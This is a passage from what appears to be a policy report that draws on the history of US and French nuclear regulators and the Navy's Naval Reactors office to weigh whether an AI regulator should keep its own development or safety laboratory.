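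William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety work at Oak Ridge, told the AEC that his staff doubted the interim criteria, because the temperature limit would not prevent brittleness in all conditions and they could not see how the criteria would keep the core in shape. Some members of the AEC's own task force considered the computer programs behind the designs unproven. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of outside critics, went further and called for a halt to new operating licences. In December 1971 one of the AEC's licensing boards said it did not know enough about emergency cooling to license the Indian Point II plant near New York, so the AEC's internal checks could still slow the agency down.

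The AEC had hoped to settle the matter for all plants at once with public hearings, which opened in January 1972. The hearings took 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The testimony made the disagreements among the AEC's own experts public, and they became front-page news. The final rule changed only parts of the interim criteria, most visibly by lowering the temperature limit to 2,200°F.

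The AEC's regulatory staff took the failed tests seriously but did not think they revealed a fundamental flaw in existing designs, and stressed that their engineering judgement was cautious. Walker and Wellock conclude that the AEC damaged its credibility by acting hastily to avoid delays and a loss of public confidence, which made it easier to believe that the AEC put promoting nuclear power before safety.

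The dispute supports one of the arguments for keeping a laboratory. Without the tests in Idaho and Oak Ridge, the regulators would have had little besides the manufacturers' calculations, and the manufacturers thought much of this research was unnecessary. But the useful findings came from experiments that a safety laboratory could have done, not from building reactors for the market, and the development programme competed with those experiments for money. An AI regulator with a full laboratory would face the same choice every year between testing its licensees' models and training a larger one of its own.

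### What Congress divided in 1974

By then some supporters of nuclear power also wanted to break up the AEC. James Schlesinger, who succeeded Seaborg in 1971, told industry leaders not to expect the agency to fight their political and commercial battles. Critics said the AEC could not be trusted to regulate an industry it also promoted. Utilities were angry about slow licensing, and after the Arab oil embargo of 1973 Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could license plants faster. According to the NRC's *Our History*, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should promote and regulate it, though they hoped for different results.

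President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The White House memorandum presenting the bill to him, *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), lists the AEC's two main successors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received the AEC's powers to license civilian reactors and nuclear materials and to make and enforce safety rules for them. The Energy Research and Development Administration received nearly everything else, including the national laboratories, the weapons plants, the breeder programme and the Navy's reactor programme, which continued to regulate itself. According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), both agencies began on 19 January 1975. The development agency became part of the new Department of Energy in October 1977.

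Congress gave the NRC an Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research alongside its licensing offices, according to the section headings of *Title 42, Chapter 73*, the part of the United States Code that contains the Act. The headings also include NRC licensing of "selected" facilities belonging to the development agency. These were mainly waste stores and demonstration reactors, meaning reactors that supplied a utility's customers or served to show that a design was ready for the market. The development agency still supervised the safety of most of its other reactors and plants.

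This structural separation applied only to the commercial industry. A government that split an AI consortium would also have to decide whether the regulator should oversee the laboratory it had separated off. If that laboratory kept training frontier models under its own supervision, the regulator would have authority over every developer except the one that had been in the field longest.

### The new regulator and Three Mile Island

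The NRC began with the AEC's regulatory staff and rules. Walker and Wellock see one clear improvement: the NRC had the last word on safety, and development priorities were less likely to override safety concerns. In January 1979 the NRC also withdrew its full endorsement of the summary of a large risk study that the AEC had commissioned, after critics objected that the data did not support the summary's conclusions about the relative risks of nuclear power.

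Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from one of its reactors. The emergency cooling system, which had been the subject of the hearings, started as designed. But the control panel confused the operators, who did not realise that the core was losing water and sharply reduced the emergency flow. About half of the core melted. The containment building held, and very little radioactivity escaped.

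Regulators and manufacturers had concentrated on a break in a large pipe, which was also the focus of the long argument over emergency cooling. They had paid much less attention to small faults that operators might make worse. Similar malfunctions had already happened at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together and passed them on.

President Carter asked a twelve-member commission chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident at Three Mile Island. In October 1979 the Kemeny Commission concluded that some of the AEC's old promotional attitude still influenced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had sometimes put the industry's convenience before its main task of ensuring safety. It also found that the NRC was so absorbed in licensing new plants that it neglected those already running and had no proper system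 for learning from their mishaps. NRC officials tended to assume that a plant was safe if it met the regulations. The Kemeny Commission wrote that the NRC could not ensure an acceptable level of safety with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes. It recommended replacing the five NRC commissioners with a single administrator answerable to the president. Carter kept the five commissioners but strengthened the chairman's powers.

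This is strong evidence that changing an agency's legal structure does not quickly change its people. The NRC had existed for only four years, and most of its senior staff had learned their work at the AEC. An AI consortium that divested its laboratory would have a similar problem. Its licensing officers would be former colleagues of the people who had left, and would probably keep thinking about models as they had before.

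Some of the failures had little to do with promotion, though. A regulator with no interest in promoting reactors can still neglect incident reports or focus on the wrong kind of accident. Separating regulation from promotion removes one reason to overlook dangers, but it does not give a regulator the knowledge or habits needed to notice them.

The NRC's response to the accident was more encouraging. It stopped granting operating licences until February 1980, tightened operator training and testing, stationed at least two inspectors at every plant site, and set up an office to study operating experience. Nobody can know whether an undivided AEC would have done the same, but in 1971 the AEC had rushed out its cooling criteria partly to avoid licensing delays.

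### Separation as an international duty

On its blog, the NRC (2014) credits the split with having "led the way in ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry". The Kemeny findings cast doubt on that claim, and the agency is not a neutral judge of its own founding. But governments did make the separation of regulation from promotion an international obligation in Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which they adopted in 1994 and which came into force in 1996.

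In the article's first paragraph, each country agrees to establish or designate a regulatory body with adequate authority, competence, money and staff. In the second, each agrees to take appropriate steps to ensure an "effective separation" between that body's functions and those of any organisation concerned with promoting or using nuclear energy.

The article requires governments to separate the functions of regulator and promoter, but it does not bar the two from answering to the same minister. The convention has no penalties. Its members write reports on their own compliance and question one another about them at regular meetings. It applies only to civil nuclear power plants on land, which excludes research reactors and all military facilities.

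An AI treaty with an article like Article 8 would be hard to reconcile with a full laboratory, because a regulator that trains and releases frontier models is using the technology it regulates. A safety laboratory would fit much better, and the first paragraph of Article 8 could even support having one, since a regulator needs a source of competence. When governments accepted Article 8, most countries with nuclear power already had a separate regulator of some kind. A consortium's founders, however, would be promising to break up an institution they had just built. They might do better to write the duty to separate into the founding treaty, before the laboratory has staff and sponsors who want to keep it whole.

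### The Department of Energy authorises reactors again

In May 2025 President Trump partly reversed the 1974 division. By executive order he told the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power and funds its development, to start a pilot programme for new reactors outside the national laboratories. Private companies would build the reactors, and the department would authorise them in place of the NRC. The department was to approve at least three, with the goal of each reaching criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by 4 July 2026.

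The order relies on the boundary that Congress drew in 1974, under which the department may authorise its own research reactors, while the NRC licenses those that demonstrate a design for the market. The order treats the pilot reactors as research, although their developers are start-ups that intend to sell what they are testing. An AI developer could make even more use of such an exemption, because almost any frontier training run is also research. A treaty that let the old consortium laboratory approve "research" models could leave the regulator in place but remove most of its work.

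The programme met its deadline. The Department of Energy announced that Antares Nuclear's Mark-0, at the Idaho National Laboratory, was the first reactor to reach criticality. World Nuclear News' *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program* (2026) reported a second criticality in June, that of Valar Atomics' Ward 250, a reactor small enough to fly to Utah on a military aircraft. When Deployable Energy's Unity became the third, the Department of Energy (2026) declared the president's goal met. *Aalo Atomics' Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (Patel, 2026) reports a fourth by the deadline, and the Department of Energy (2026) dates that criticality to early on Saturday, 4 July.

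At least three of the four were zero-power demonstrations, in which the chain reaction produces almost no heat. They show that the builders understood the core's nuclear physics and could assemble and start it, but they show very little about how a reactor behaves when it is hot and loses its coolant, the sort of problem that surprised the AEC in 1970. The department has also begun to authorise longer operation. On 24 July, after a readiness review, it cleared the company Oklo to start its Groves test reactor near Lockhart, Texas. According to World Nuclear News' *Oklo cleared to start up test reactor* (2026), Oklo could then load fuel, run start-up tests and operate the reactor.

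It is too early to say whether the department has judged the reactors leniently. Its position resembles the AEC's in 1956, since it had a public deadline that it could meet only by approving reactors. It celebrated the goal in its headlines on the third and fourth reactors, much as Strauss had looked forward to his ground-breaking. But it is sensible to accept more risk in a test reactor than in a large power station, and the United States had gone a long time without trying many new designs.

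More depends on how the NRC uses the results. Another of the president's May 2025 orders told it to create a faster route for designs that the Department of Energy or the military had tested, and not to reopen risks that those departments had already dealt with. On 22 October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets commercial applicants use analyses and data from those tests (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). Using another agency's data is reasonable, and the AEC's regulators would have welcomed more of it. But if NRC staff also have to accept the Department of Energy's conclusions, the department that promotes nuclear power will have done part of the licensing of commercial power stations, even though the two agencies remain legally separate. The first test will come when a company from the pilot programme applies for a commercial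 licence and the NRC's engineers disagree with something the department approved.

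## Safety research inside nuclear regulators in the United States and France

The Nixon administration's bill to break up the AEC would have left the new regulator without researchers of its own. The regulator could have borrowed the development agency's staff or hired contractors, much as the AEC's regulators already did. *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, a June 1974 report by the Senate Committee on Government Operations, argued that the separation would be incomplete if the regulator could only evaluate other people's research. It proposed a research office independent of the programmes that promoted nuclear power.

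The senators expected most of the AEC's 54 safety research staff to move to the NRC. These staff were managers who planned and supervised experiments. Outside contractors ran the experiments, mostly in facilities that the AEC owned. The NRC got the managers, but nearly all of those facilities went to the development agency.

The U.S. Senate's *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the conference report that settled the final text in October, contained provisions meant to make up for this. The development agency and every other federal agency had to do research for the NRC on request, at the NRC's expense. The agencies also had to consult the NRC's staff on matters of common interest and let them into their facilities, so that the staff could gain the expertise they needed for licensing.

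### What counts as confirmatory research

The Act gave the NRC research staff for "confirmatory assessment" connected with licensing and other regulation. These researchers might repeat a manufacturer's calculation with their own computer program, or run an experiment to test whether such programs are reliable. They do not design reactors or supply the basic data for a design, because the NRC would then have to judge applications based on its own work.

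Research of this kind starts from a claim that somebody has already made, which may be too late if the experiment takes years. Congress and the NRC both loosened the restriction. A 1977 amendment, in the U.S. Code (2016), required the NRC to prepare a long-term plan for developing new or improved safety systems, which comes close to design work. In 1997 the commissioners decided that the research programme should also explore problems that might emerge later (Hoyle, 1997, *Staff Requirements*). An AI regulator would need the same latitude to study a new training method before any licensee applied to use it. It could do so without training a frontier model, but the more its staff improved the method, the more of their own work they would have to defend.

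### The Loss-of-Fluid Test

The NRC inherited the programme for LOFT, a test reactor in Idaho. Delays to LOFT had left the AEC without data in the dispute over emergency cooling. The development agency still owned the reactor, and a contractor ran it. Its core produced 50 megawatts of heat, compared with about 3,000 in a typical large power reactor. The designers used this ratio, one to sixty, to scale the volume of coolant and the width of its channels wherever they could, according to *LOFT/L3-, Loss of Fluid Test, 7. NRC L3 Small Break LOCA Experiment* (1992). The operators imitated a broken pipe by opening fast valves at the end of one coolant loop to let the water escape.

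The *Review of LOFT Large Break experiments* records six large-break tests without nuclear heat and five with it. In the non-nuclear tests, less than 30 per cent of the emergency water bypassed the core, compared with about 90 per cent in the crude semiscale tests of 1970. The first nuclear test took place in December 1978.

The first two nuclear tests at LOFT went better than computer models had predicted. Leach and Linebarger report in *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0* that water rewetted the fuel cladding across the whole core in both tests, which kept the fuel from getting hotter. Their calculations suggested that this would probably happen in a large commercial reactor too. In the second test, a model based on the licensing rules' cautious assumptions overestimated the peak cladding temperature by about 575°C.

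In 1988 the NRC changed its emergency cooling rule, drawing on LOFT and other research from the intervening years. Applicants had been required to use a set of deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They could now calculate realistically what would happen, provided they also estimated the uncertainty in the result. The 2,200°F limit stayed. Some plants whose power had been limited by the old calculations could then apply to raise it.

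The Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) is good evidence that a regulator should have its own safety laboratory. The manufacturers had been right that the emergency systems worked better than the early tests suggested, but the regulator had to run its own experiments to establish this. A regulator that sold a product in competition with its licensees would have had a commercial reason to keep the stricter rule.

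The test reactor also proved adaptable. After Three Mile Island, researchers used it to study small breaks and the loss of feedwater, which had started the accident. The OECD NEA's *LOFT/L2-3, Loss of Fluid Test, 2nd NRC L2 Large Break LOCA Experiment* lists both types of experiment. An agency that had to commission a new facility after each unexpected problem would have waited much longer to study it.

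### Other people's laboratories

The duty to help the NRC did not require anyone to keep a test facility open. According to the National Academies' *Eliminating Barriers to an Effective Program of Nuclear Safety Research*, by 1986 the owners of all American facilities for large-scale experiments on existing types of commercial reactor planned to close them. In 2001 a panel of 17 experts from industry, government, universities and public interest groups found that much of what remained at the national laboratories was ageing and expensive to run. The NRC had been using obsolete or inadequate government facilities to stay independent, according to the summary of the panel's views in the NRC's *Role and Direction of Nuclear Regulatory Research*. Most of the panel wanted the NRC to share more research with industry, the Department of Energy and foreign laboratories, but worried about whether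 it could make independent decisions using other people's data.

The national laboratories also have conflicts of interest, because they work for the Department of Energy and sometimes for companies that the NRC regulates. Since 1978 the Atomic Energy Act has therefore required anyone seeking a research contract with the NRC to disclose other work and relationships that might bias the results. The NRC can normally award the contract only if it finds that a conflict is unlikely or that the contractor has avoided it. It can make an exception in the national interest, but must then limit the conflict as far as possible.

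These rules help with a specific conflict, such as when a laboratory wants to test a pump for the NRC while advising its manufacturer. They help much less when a laboratory gets most of its money from the Department of Energy, particularly if no other laboratory has the right equipment. An AI regulator that gave up its computing cluster would have the same problem if it then had to rent from the consortium's old development arm or from a licensee. Legislators could write access and priority into the law, as Congress did in 1974, but the regulator would do better to own enough computing power for its routine tests.

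### How the research office lost researchers

The National Academies' reviewers were more worried about the NRC's management than about its budget. The research office had more than 200 professional staff, but fewer and fewer of the senior ones had done research. In 1981 the NRC had merged the office with the one that wrote technical standards, and former standards staff gradually replaced the research managers. The reviewers suggested separating the research and standards offices again and hiring active researchers, if necessary on two-year leave from other employers.

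They also found almost no research on human factors in the annual budget, even after the operators' mistakes at Three Mile Island. The licensing staff took little interest in the research. The research office sent them letters summarising its results, but the letters apparently went unread or were of no use. The National Academies recommended that the two groups meet at least once a week. The Food and Drug Administration, the American medicines regulator, has gone further and had some of its vaccine researchers review applications themselves.

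Fifteen years later, the NRC's panel still saw departures and budget cuts eroding expertise in some technical fields, and it thought funding was dangerously low. Licensees' fees paid for most of the research, and several panel members objected to charging licensees for work on problems that had not yet come up.

A safety laboratory can thus decline even when the law that created it stays the same. This happened partly because nuclear power had become unpopular and offered researchers uncertain careers, whereas an AI regulator would more likely lose staff to a booming industry. The reviewers wanted more people with recent research experience, better facilities, and closer contact between researchers and the officials who used their results. Neither group of reviewers thought that the NRC should start building reactors to keep its staff competent.

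### France merges its experts with its regulator

In France, the experts worked in a separate institution from the regulator. The Institut de radioprotection et de sûreté nucléaire (IRSN), founded in 2001, did research and assessed the safety of nuclear sites. The Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), an independent authority since 2006, made the decisions and did no research. In 2024 IRSN sent ASN 179 expert opinions, according to ASNR (2025), the authority that replaced them both. IRSN published its opinions, so outsiders could compare its advice with ASN's decisions.

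The government wanted to merge ASN and IRSN because it was planning six new reactors, studying eight more and keeping old ones running longer. It argued that a single body could examine these projects faster, and that pooling staff would make the regulator stronger and more attractive to specialists. Deputies rejected a first attempt in March 2023. In May 2024 parliament passed a law whose title includes the aim of reviving the nuclear industry. On 1 January 2025 the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR) took over ASN and most of IRSN.

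Many of the experts opposed the merger. The trade union confederation CGT argued in its *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l’IRSN* that whoever makes a decision should not control the risk assessment that precedes it. According to the record of a hearing at the Assemblée nationale, IRSN's works council unanimously opposed the decrees that carried out the merger. Before the merger, IRSN could publish an opinion that ASN found inconvenient, and ASN's president had no authority over the people who wrote it. ASNR's president is in charge of both the experts and the officials who handle applications.

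Parliament had foreseen some of this and required the new authority, ASNR, to present its internal rules before adopting them. It did so on 16 January 2025 before OPECST, the parliamentary office that assesses science and technology. According to OPECST's *Présentation du projet de règlement intérieur de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire* (2025), ASNR would have one person lead the expert assessment of each application and another coordinate the decision. It would normally publish the expert opinion at the same time as the decision. Experts could also raise a safety concern without being asked.

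Maxime Laisney, a deputy who had opposed the merger, pointed out that the same engineer could be an expert on one application and a case officer on the next. He doubted people could keep moving between two professional cultures, and thought operators might speak less openly to someone with a say in the decision. He asked for separate units with separate chains of command. Pierre-Marie Abadie, ASNR's president, refused. He said that both jobs needed engineers with the same skills, and that some groups, such as the specialists in human and organisational factors, were too small to divide. A fellow commissioner added that the large operators she had spoken to were not at all worried about mixed teams.

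Abadie's point about small groups is serious, and it would apply to AI, where only a few people may understand a given type of model well. But the rule on publication limits outside scrutiny more than it seems to. When an opinion appears together with the decision, outsiders can still check whether the authority followed its experts, but it is too late to use the opinion to argue for a different result. If the experts and those responsible for the decision disagree, their common superiors can settle the matter before anyone else hears of it. Laisney and another deputy, Dominique Voynet, also noticed that the rules set no deadline for publishing opinions that did not lead to a decision.

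### The first two years

The early assessments come mostly from ASNR itself. Its director general, Gupta (2026), reports in *2025, une première année de fonctionnement décisive au service de nos missions* that the authority kept all its work going during the merger, although the teams doing the core work were still awaiting their final organisation in March 2026. ASNR had 2,126 staff at the end of 2025, including 367 qualified inspectors, according to its *Les acteurs du contrôle de la sûreté nucléaire et de la radioprotection* (2026).

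The law also required an ethics commission, which first met on 11 December 2025, almost a year after ASNR began work. Until then a single ethics officer had handled 91 cases, including 21 about staff members' next jobs. The commission gives its opinion when there is serious doubt about whether someone may leave for a private company, so it may become one of the more important safeguards. Gupta considers it essential that people move between ASNR and the operators it regulates, because specialists are scarce and both sides learn from it. Abadie came from the national agency for radioactive waste, and takes no part in decisions on waste.

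In June 2026, two decades after the law that made ASN independent, ASNR joined a national transparency committee (HCTISN) and the association of local information committees (ANCCLI) in praising the French model of transparency and independence. *20 ans de la loi relative à la transparence* (2026) is a sign that relations between the three bodies are good, but an anniversary statement is hardly an evaluation. ASNR has promised Parliament a second report on the reform in 2026, and regulators from other countries will review it in 2027. To answer the critics, somebody would have to compare expert opinions from before and after 2025 to see whether the experts now disagree with the final decisions less often.

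### Staying current without building

French law separates research from operation more clearly than American law does. ASNR may use radioactive materials in its own laboratories, but may not run any facility in the class that includes reactors and fuel plants. It inspects these laboratories as it would anyone else's, using staff with no connection to the work, and publishes the results. A similar rule could let an AI regulator run models and train small ones for experiments, but forbid it to train any above the licensing threshold.

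When the French experts need a reactor for a test, they use one owned by another organisation, as the Americans did in Idaho. IRSN used CABRI, a research reactor in the south of France, to study how fuel behaves during a sudden surge of power. CABRI belongs to the CEA, the state research body that also develops reactors. IRSN did not regulate the CEA, but since the merger its experts have been part of ASNR, which does. ASNR therefore depends on an organisation it regulates for some of its evidence.

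Nuclear regulators in both countries have managed for decades without building power reactors, but their field moves slowly. LOFT's first nuclear test came eleven years after the tests were planned, and the NRC changed its rule ten years after that. The results were still useful in 1988 because utilities were running the same kind of reactor. Frontier models change within months, so a study that took as long as LOFT would describe models that nobody had used for years.

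An AI regulator also could not easily build a one-sixtieth-scale copy of a frontier model. LOFT's designers knew roughly how heat and water would behave at a smaller scale, but a model trained with a sixtieth of the computing power may lack the abilities that make the large one dangerous. A safety laboratory for AI would have to get the licensees' own models early enough for its tests to affect the decision on release.

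## Naval Reactors, a builder that regulates itself

Naval Reactors, the office in charge of nuclear propulsion for the US Navy, designs reactors, has them built, supervises their operation, and writes and enforces their safety rules. Neither the NRC nor its French counterpart builds reactors. Congress kept Naval Reactors whole when it broke up the AEC in 1974. The office's very good safety record is the best evidence that a regulator could keep a full laboratory without becoming careless.

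Hyman Rickover, then a Navy captain and later an admiral, went to Oak Ridge in 1946 to learn how reactors work. In August 1948 the Navy put him in charge of a new nuclear power branch. He also held a post at the Atomic Energy Commission, and the office still belongs to both the Navy and a civilian agency, now the Department of Energy. Rickover ran the office for more than 33 years.

### How the office works

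President Reagan put the arrangement into an executive order on 1 February 1982, as Rickover retired. The order gives one director responsibility for everything from research to the disposal of old reactors, including "prescribing and enforcing standards and regulations" for safety (Reagan Library, 1982). The director must have a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion and serves for eight years, unless the secretaries of both departments agree to shorten or extend the term. A law keeps the order in force until Congress changes it (FindLaw, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, 2024). The eight-year term is the longest fixed term in the American military, and it makes a director less dependent on the goodwill of whoever decides on the next posting.

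The fullest public description comes from NASA (2003), which studied the office to improve its own safety practices. Headquarters then had about 380 people, 300 of them engineers. Two laboratories with about 5,500 staff, Bettis near Pittsburgh and Knolls near Schenectady, did the detailed design. The government owns both, contractors run them, and they work only for the Navy's programme. Another 240 officials from Naval Reactors worked at laboratories, shipyards and contractors' plants. They audited the work, and those at the shipyards could stop an operation they considered unsafe.

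For a new reactor, headquarters first sets the main requirements, such as which valves and pumps need a backup. One laboratory leads the design and the other reviews it. The laboratories must make their technical recommendations without first finding out what headquarters would approve. An engineer at headquarters then drafts a reply and sends it to every section whose work it affects, with a pink copy for the director. Anyone who still objects after discussion writes a dissent, and the director hears both sides before deciding. Before a new reactor starts up, a team from headquarters examines the crew. The director personally authorises the first chain reaction and also supervises the first sea trials.

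Naval Reactors has a reactor safety section, but it has no veto, and its head has the same say as the other 24 section heads. Naval Reactors has deliberately avoided giving safety to a separate department, because it wants the engineers who design a valve or write a procedure to remain responsible for its safety. This arrangement at headquarters is nearly the opposite of internal separation. The main internal checks are between headquarters and the laboratories, and between the two laboratories.

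### Rickover's principles

Rickover believed that only an individual could be responsible. "You may delegate it, but it is still with you," he wrote. He thought that if nobody could name the person responsible when something went wrong, nobody had ever really been responsible. He also wanted his staff to be able to argue well for views they opposed, and to put important arguments in writing, where weak points are harder to hide.

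NASA found that the office still worked this way. Its engineers were supposed to treat their analyses and decisions as their own for the rest of their careers. The reactor in a Virginia-class submarine should run for 33 years without refuelling, so an engineer who approves a shortcut may still be there when it fails. Engineers also write "Why?" documents to explain their decisions to their successors. The contractors who run the laboratories get a fixed fee and no bonuses, so they do not earn more by finishing early.

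Crews and shipyards have to report even small faults. In the early 1990s the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, spent 14 months examining the programme. It read more than 1,700 of the roughly 12,000 incident reports from the land-based prototype reactors. Most concerned minor problems such as blown fuses and loose wires, which staff had reviewed thoroughly. The auditors found no significant deficiencies in environmental, health and safety practices at the laboratories and related sites.

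The office also studies accidents outside its own program. At Three Mile Island, more than 50 alarms were active before the accident, and about 100 more followed. A naval reactor has alarms only for problems that need an operator's response, and crews do not routinely run it with uncorrected alarms.

The NRC and its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel that had warned the AEC about the Michigan breeder, review the safety analysis for each new type of naval reactor plant. They advise Naval Reactors but do not license its reactors. According to NASA, this is the only regular outside review of naval reactor safety.

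### The safety record

At the end of 2024 the office operated 97 reactors and had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025). A later Navy article, DVIDS's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*, puts the total above 7,700. NASA wrote in 2003 that the programme had "never experienced a reactor accident". WTOP's *America 250* (2026) claims only that no reactor accident has led to loss of life at sea.

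If there really have been no accidents in 7,700 reactor-years and the risk has been constant, the true accident rate is probably below one in about 2,600 reactor-years (at 95 per cent confidence). That is a good result, but it cannot show that accidents are as rare as the designers intend.

The Navy has also lost two nuclear submarines, *Thresher* in 1963 and *Scorpion* in 1968, and counts neither as a reactor accident. But a reactor can contribute to the loss of a crew without being damaged. The Navy's inquiry into *Thresher* concluded that flooding probably came first and that the reactor then shut down, leaving the submarine without the power to drive itself to the surface.

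The office's limit on radiation doses is the clearest sign that it is strict with itself. Federal rules used to allow workers up to 3 rem (a unit of radiation dose) in a quarter, or 12 in a year, provided their lifetime total stayed within another limit. In 1967 Naval Reactors set a limit of 5 rem a year. Mueller, Caskey and Tyson (2026), in *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities*, note that the federal limit of 5 rem came 27 years later. That comparison is a little generous to Naval Reactors because, according to the same report, the AEC adopted this limit for itself in 1974, although the NRC's licensees did not have to follow it until 1994. Nobody in the naval programme has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979.

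Much of this evidence comes from Naval Reactors itself, and most of the office's technical requirements are secret. A Naval Reactors official checked NASA's description of the programme for accuracy. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2003), which oversees safety at the nation's nuclear weapons sites, praised the office's commitment to protecting the public, but relied on the office's own reports and NASA's study. The General Accounting Office's audit is better evidence, because the auditors had free access to people, sites and records.

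### What NASA recommended

NASA began its study in August 2002. The first volume, NASA (2002), examined SUBSAFE, the Navy's programme for keeping water out of its submarines. NASA suspended the work after the space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew, and resumed it in April. The second volume, published in July 2003, called Naval Reactors a "world-class" example of an organisation that handles dangerous technology reliably.

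NASA nevertheless recommended stronger engineering and safety bodies that were independent of its projects, rather than combining building and checking as Naval Reactors does. Its project managers had full authority over the technical requirements of their own projects and could sign waivers when a design fell short. NASA suggested SUBSAFE as a possible model. The Navy uses SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors in the same submarine. For the parts outside the reactor plant, project managers need the agreement of a separate technical authority, and SUBSAFE's own auditors check that the work complies.

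NASA also noted that the operators of a naval reactor usually have time to respond to a fault, whereas a fault in the shuttle could quickly lead to disaster. Strict self-regulation is easier when mistakes can be corrected. Developers could also correct some failures of AI models, but they cannot recall a model once somebody has stolen or published its weights.

NASA's study describes an "independence dilemma", in which reviewers who are both independent and well informed are hard to find. The people who know most about a technology usually work on it, and outsiders who are free to criticise it are often out of date. Naval Reactors deals with this by relying mainly on insiders and adding an occasional outside review.

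### One customer and no rivals

The office builds reactors only for the Navy, whose crews live beside them. The ships that carry them are welcome in more than 150 ports in over 50 foreign countries and dependencies, and a serious accident could close many of those ports to them. The office therefore has strong reasons of its own to be careful. A full laboratory that sold AI models would have weaker reasons, because much of the harm from a bad model could fall on people who never bought it.

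Naval Reactors does not license competitors to put their reactors in submarines. It depends on some 30 to 35 critical suppliers, and many of the main ones sell much of their output to the nuclear navy. It can choose firms it trusts and keep them for decades. A licensing body would have to treat applicants equally, give reasons for refusing them, and protect one company's secrets from another. Because Naval Reactors has never had to do this, its record of holding itself to strict standards is not evidence that a builder can regulate other companies fairly.

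Some of Naval Reactors' strengths would be problems in a licensing body. Engineers who expect to answer for a design throughout their careers will know it very well, but they shouldn't be the ones who choose between it and a competitor's. A director who personally settles technical disputes provides clear leadership, but a losing applicant would want someone else to appeal to.

The outside review would also be hard to copy. Naval Reactors can call on the NRC because Congress created a separate civilian regulator with its own experts. A successor regulator with a full laboratory would itself be the expert regulator for everyone else, so there would be no obvious equivalent of the NRC to review its own models. Governments would have to set up a second body or give the task to national testing institutes.

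### The cost in variety

Rickover began with two designs. Westinghouse developed a pressurized-water reactor, which uses ordinary water under high pressure to carry heat away from the core, and General Electric developed one cooled by liquid metal. The first went to sea in *Nautilus* in 1955 and the second in *Seawolf* in 1957. *Seawolf* ran successfully until its first refuelling, but by then the Navy had concluded from experience that pressurized water suited ships better, and it has used pressurized-water reactors in every nuclear warship since. By its 75th anniversary the programme had operated 33 different designs, according to Seapower's *Naval Reactors Celebrates 75 Years*, nearly all of them pressurized-water reactors. This similarity suits a fleet because crews can move between ships and engineers can apply experience with each reactor to the next.

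The design then spread to civilian power. Naval Reactors and a local utility developed the Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957 as the world's first full-scale nuclear plant built only to produce electricity. The American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* describes how former naval staff became designers, plant managers and regulators in the civilian industry. When Naval Reactors later tested a breeder reactor at Shippingport, it built one cooled by ordinary water.

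In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, the economist Robin Cowan (1990) argues that this head start decided which reactor the world would use. Cowan's argument rests on increasing returns, meaning that a technology gets better and cheaper as people use it and learn more about it. Buyers choose whatever works best at the time, so the leading design gets used more and improves further. An early lead can therefore grow into what economists call *lock-in*, where one design dominates the market even if another would have been better after the same amount of development.

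Cowan's evidence is the history of light-water reactors, the family that includes pressurized-water reactors. The Navy paid for years of work on them before there was a civilian market. It wanted a compact engine for submarines, while a power company cares much more about the cost of electricity. When utilities began to buy reactors, light water was the design American manufacturers knew best. The United States then promoted it in Western Europe with loans and enriched fuel, and in the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete plants at fixed prices, at a heavy loss. By the time other designs were ready to compete, light water was entrenched. France gave up its own gas-cooled reactors for light water in 1969.

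Later writers have mostly accepted this account. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* points out that in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, and it attributes light water's success largely to factors other than the technology. Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) goes further, arguing that light water blocked designs that were both safer and cheaper. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* also holds that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor, even after severe accidents.

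The evidence that light water had a head start is stronger than the evidence that it was the worse design, because nobody knows how a gas-cooled reactor would have performed after the same investment. The alternatives were also tried more than the word "lock-in" suggests. Britain and France ran gas-cooled reactors for years, Canada still uses heavy water, and the Navy itself took a liquid-metal reactor to sea. Less familiar designs may look safer partly because they have had fewer chances to fail, and the reactor that partly melted in Michigan was cooled by liquid sodium. But if Cowan is even roughly right, the choice of a submarine reactor strongly influenced which type of reactor much of the world would use for nuclear power.

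Naval Reactors passed its preferred kind of reactor on to the commercial industry without licensing a single commercial plant, so the effect did not depend on a regulator favoring its own designs in licensing. An exclusive AI consortium could likewise pass its preferred kind of model on to a whole industry just by spending years and vast sums on it while nobody else was allowed to build. Divesting afterwards would stop the regulator from adding to that model's lead but would not remove it.

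The consortium's founders might welcome locking the industry into their design if it really were safer. But they could choose early and never learn what they had missed. To reduce that risk, the consortium could develop at least two designs until it had real experience with both, as Rickover did with *Nautilus* and *Seawolf*.

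## The American vaccine regulator and its own rubella strain

Unlike Naval Reactors, the Division of Biologics Standards, which licensed vaccines in the United States from 1955 to 1972, had to choose between its own design and a competitor's. In the 1960s two of its scientists developed HPV-77, a weakened strain of the rubella virus for use in vaccines, and in 1969 the Division licensed a vaccine made from it. A rival strain, RA 27/3, proved better. Britain licensed it in December 1970, but the United States didn't until the end of the decade.

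### A licensor with laboratories

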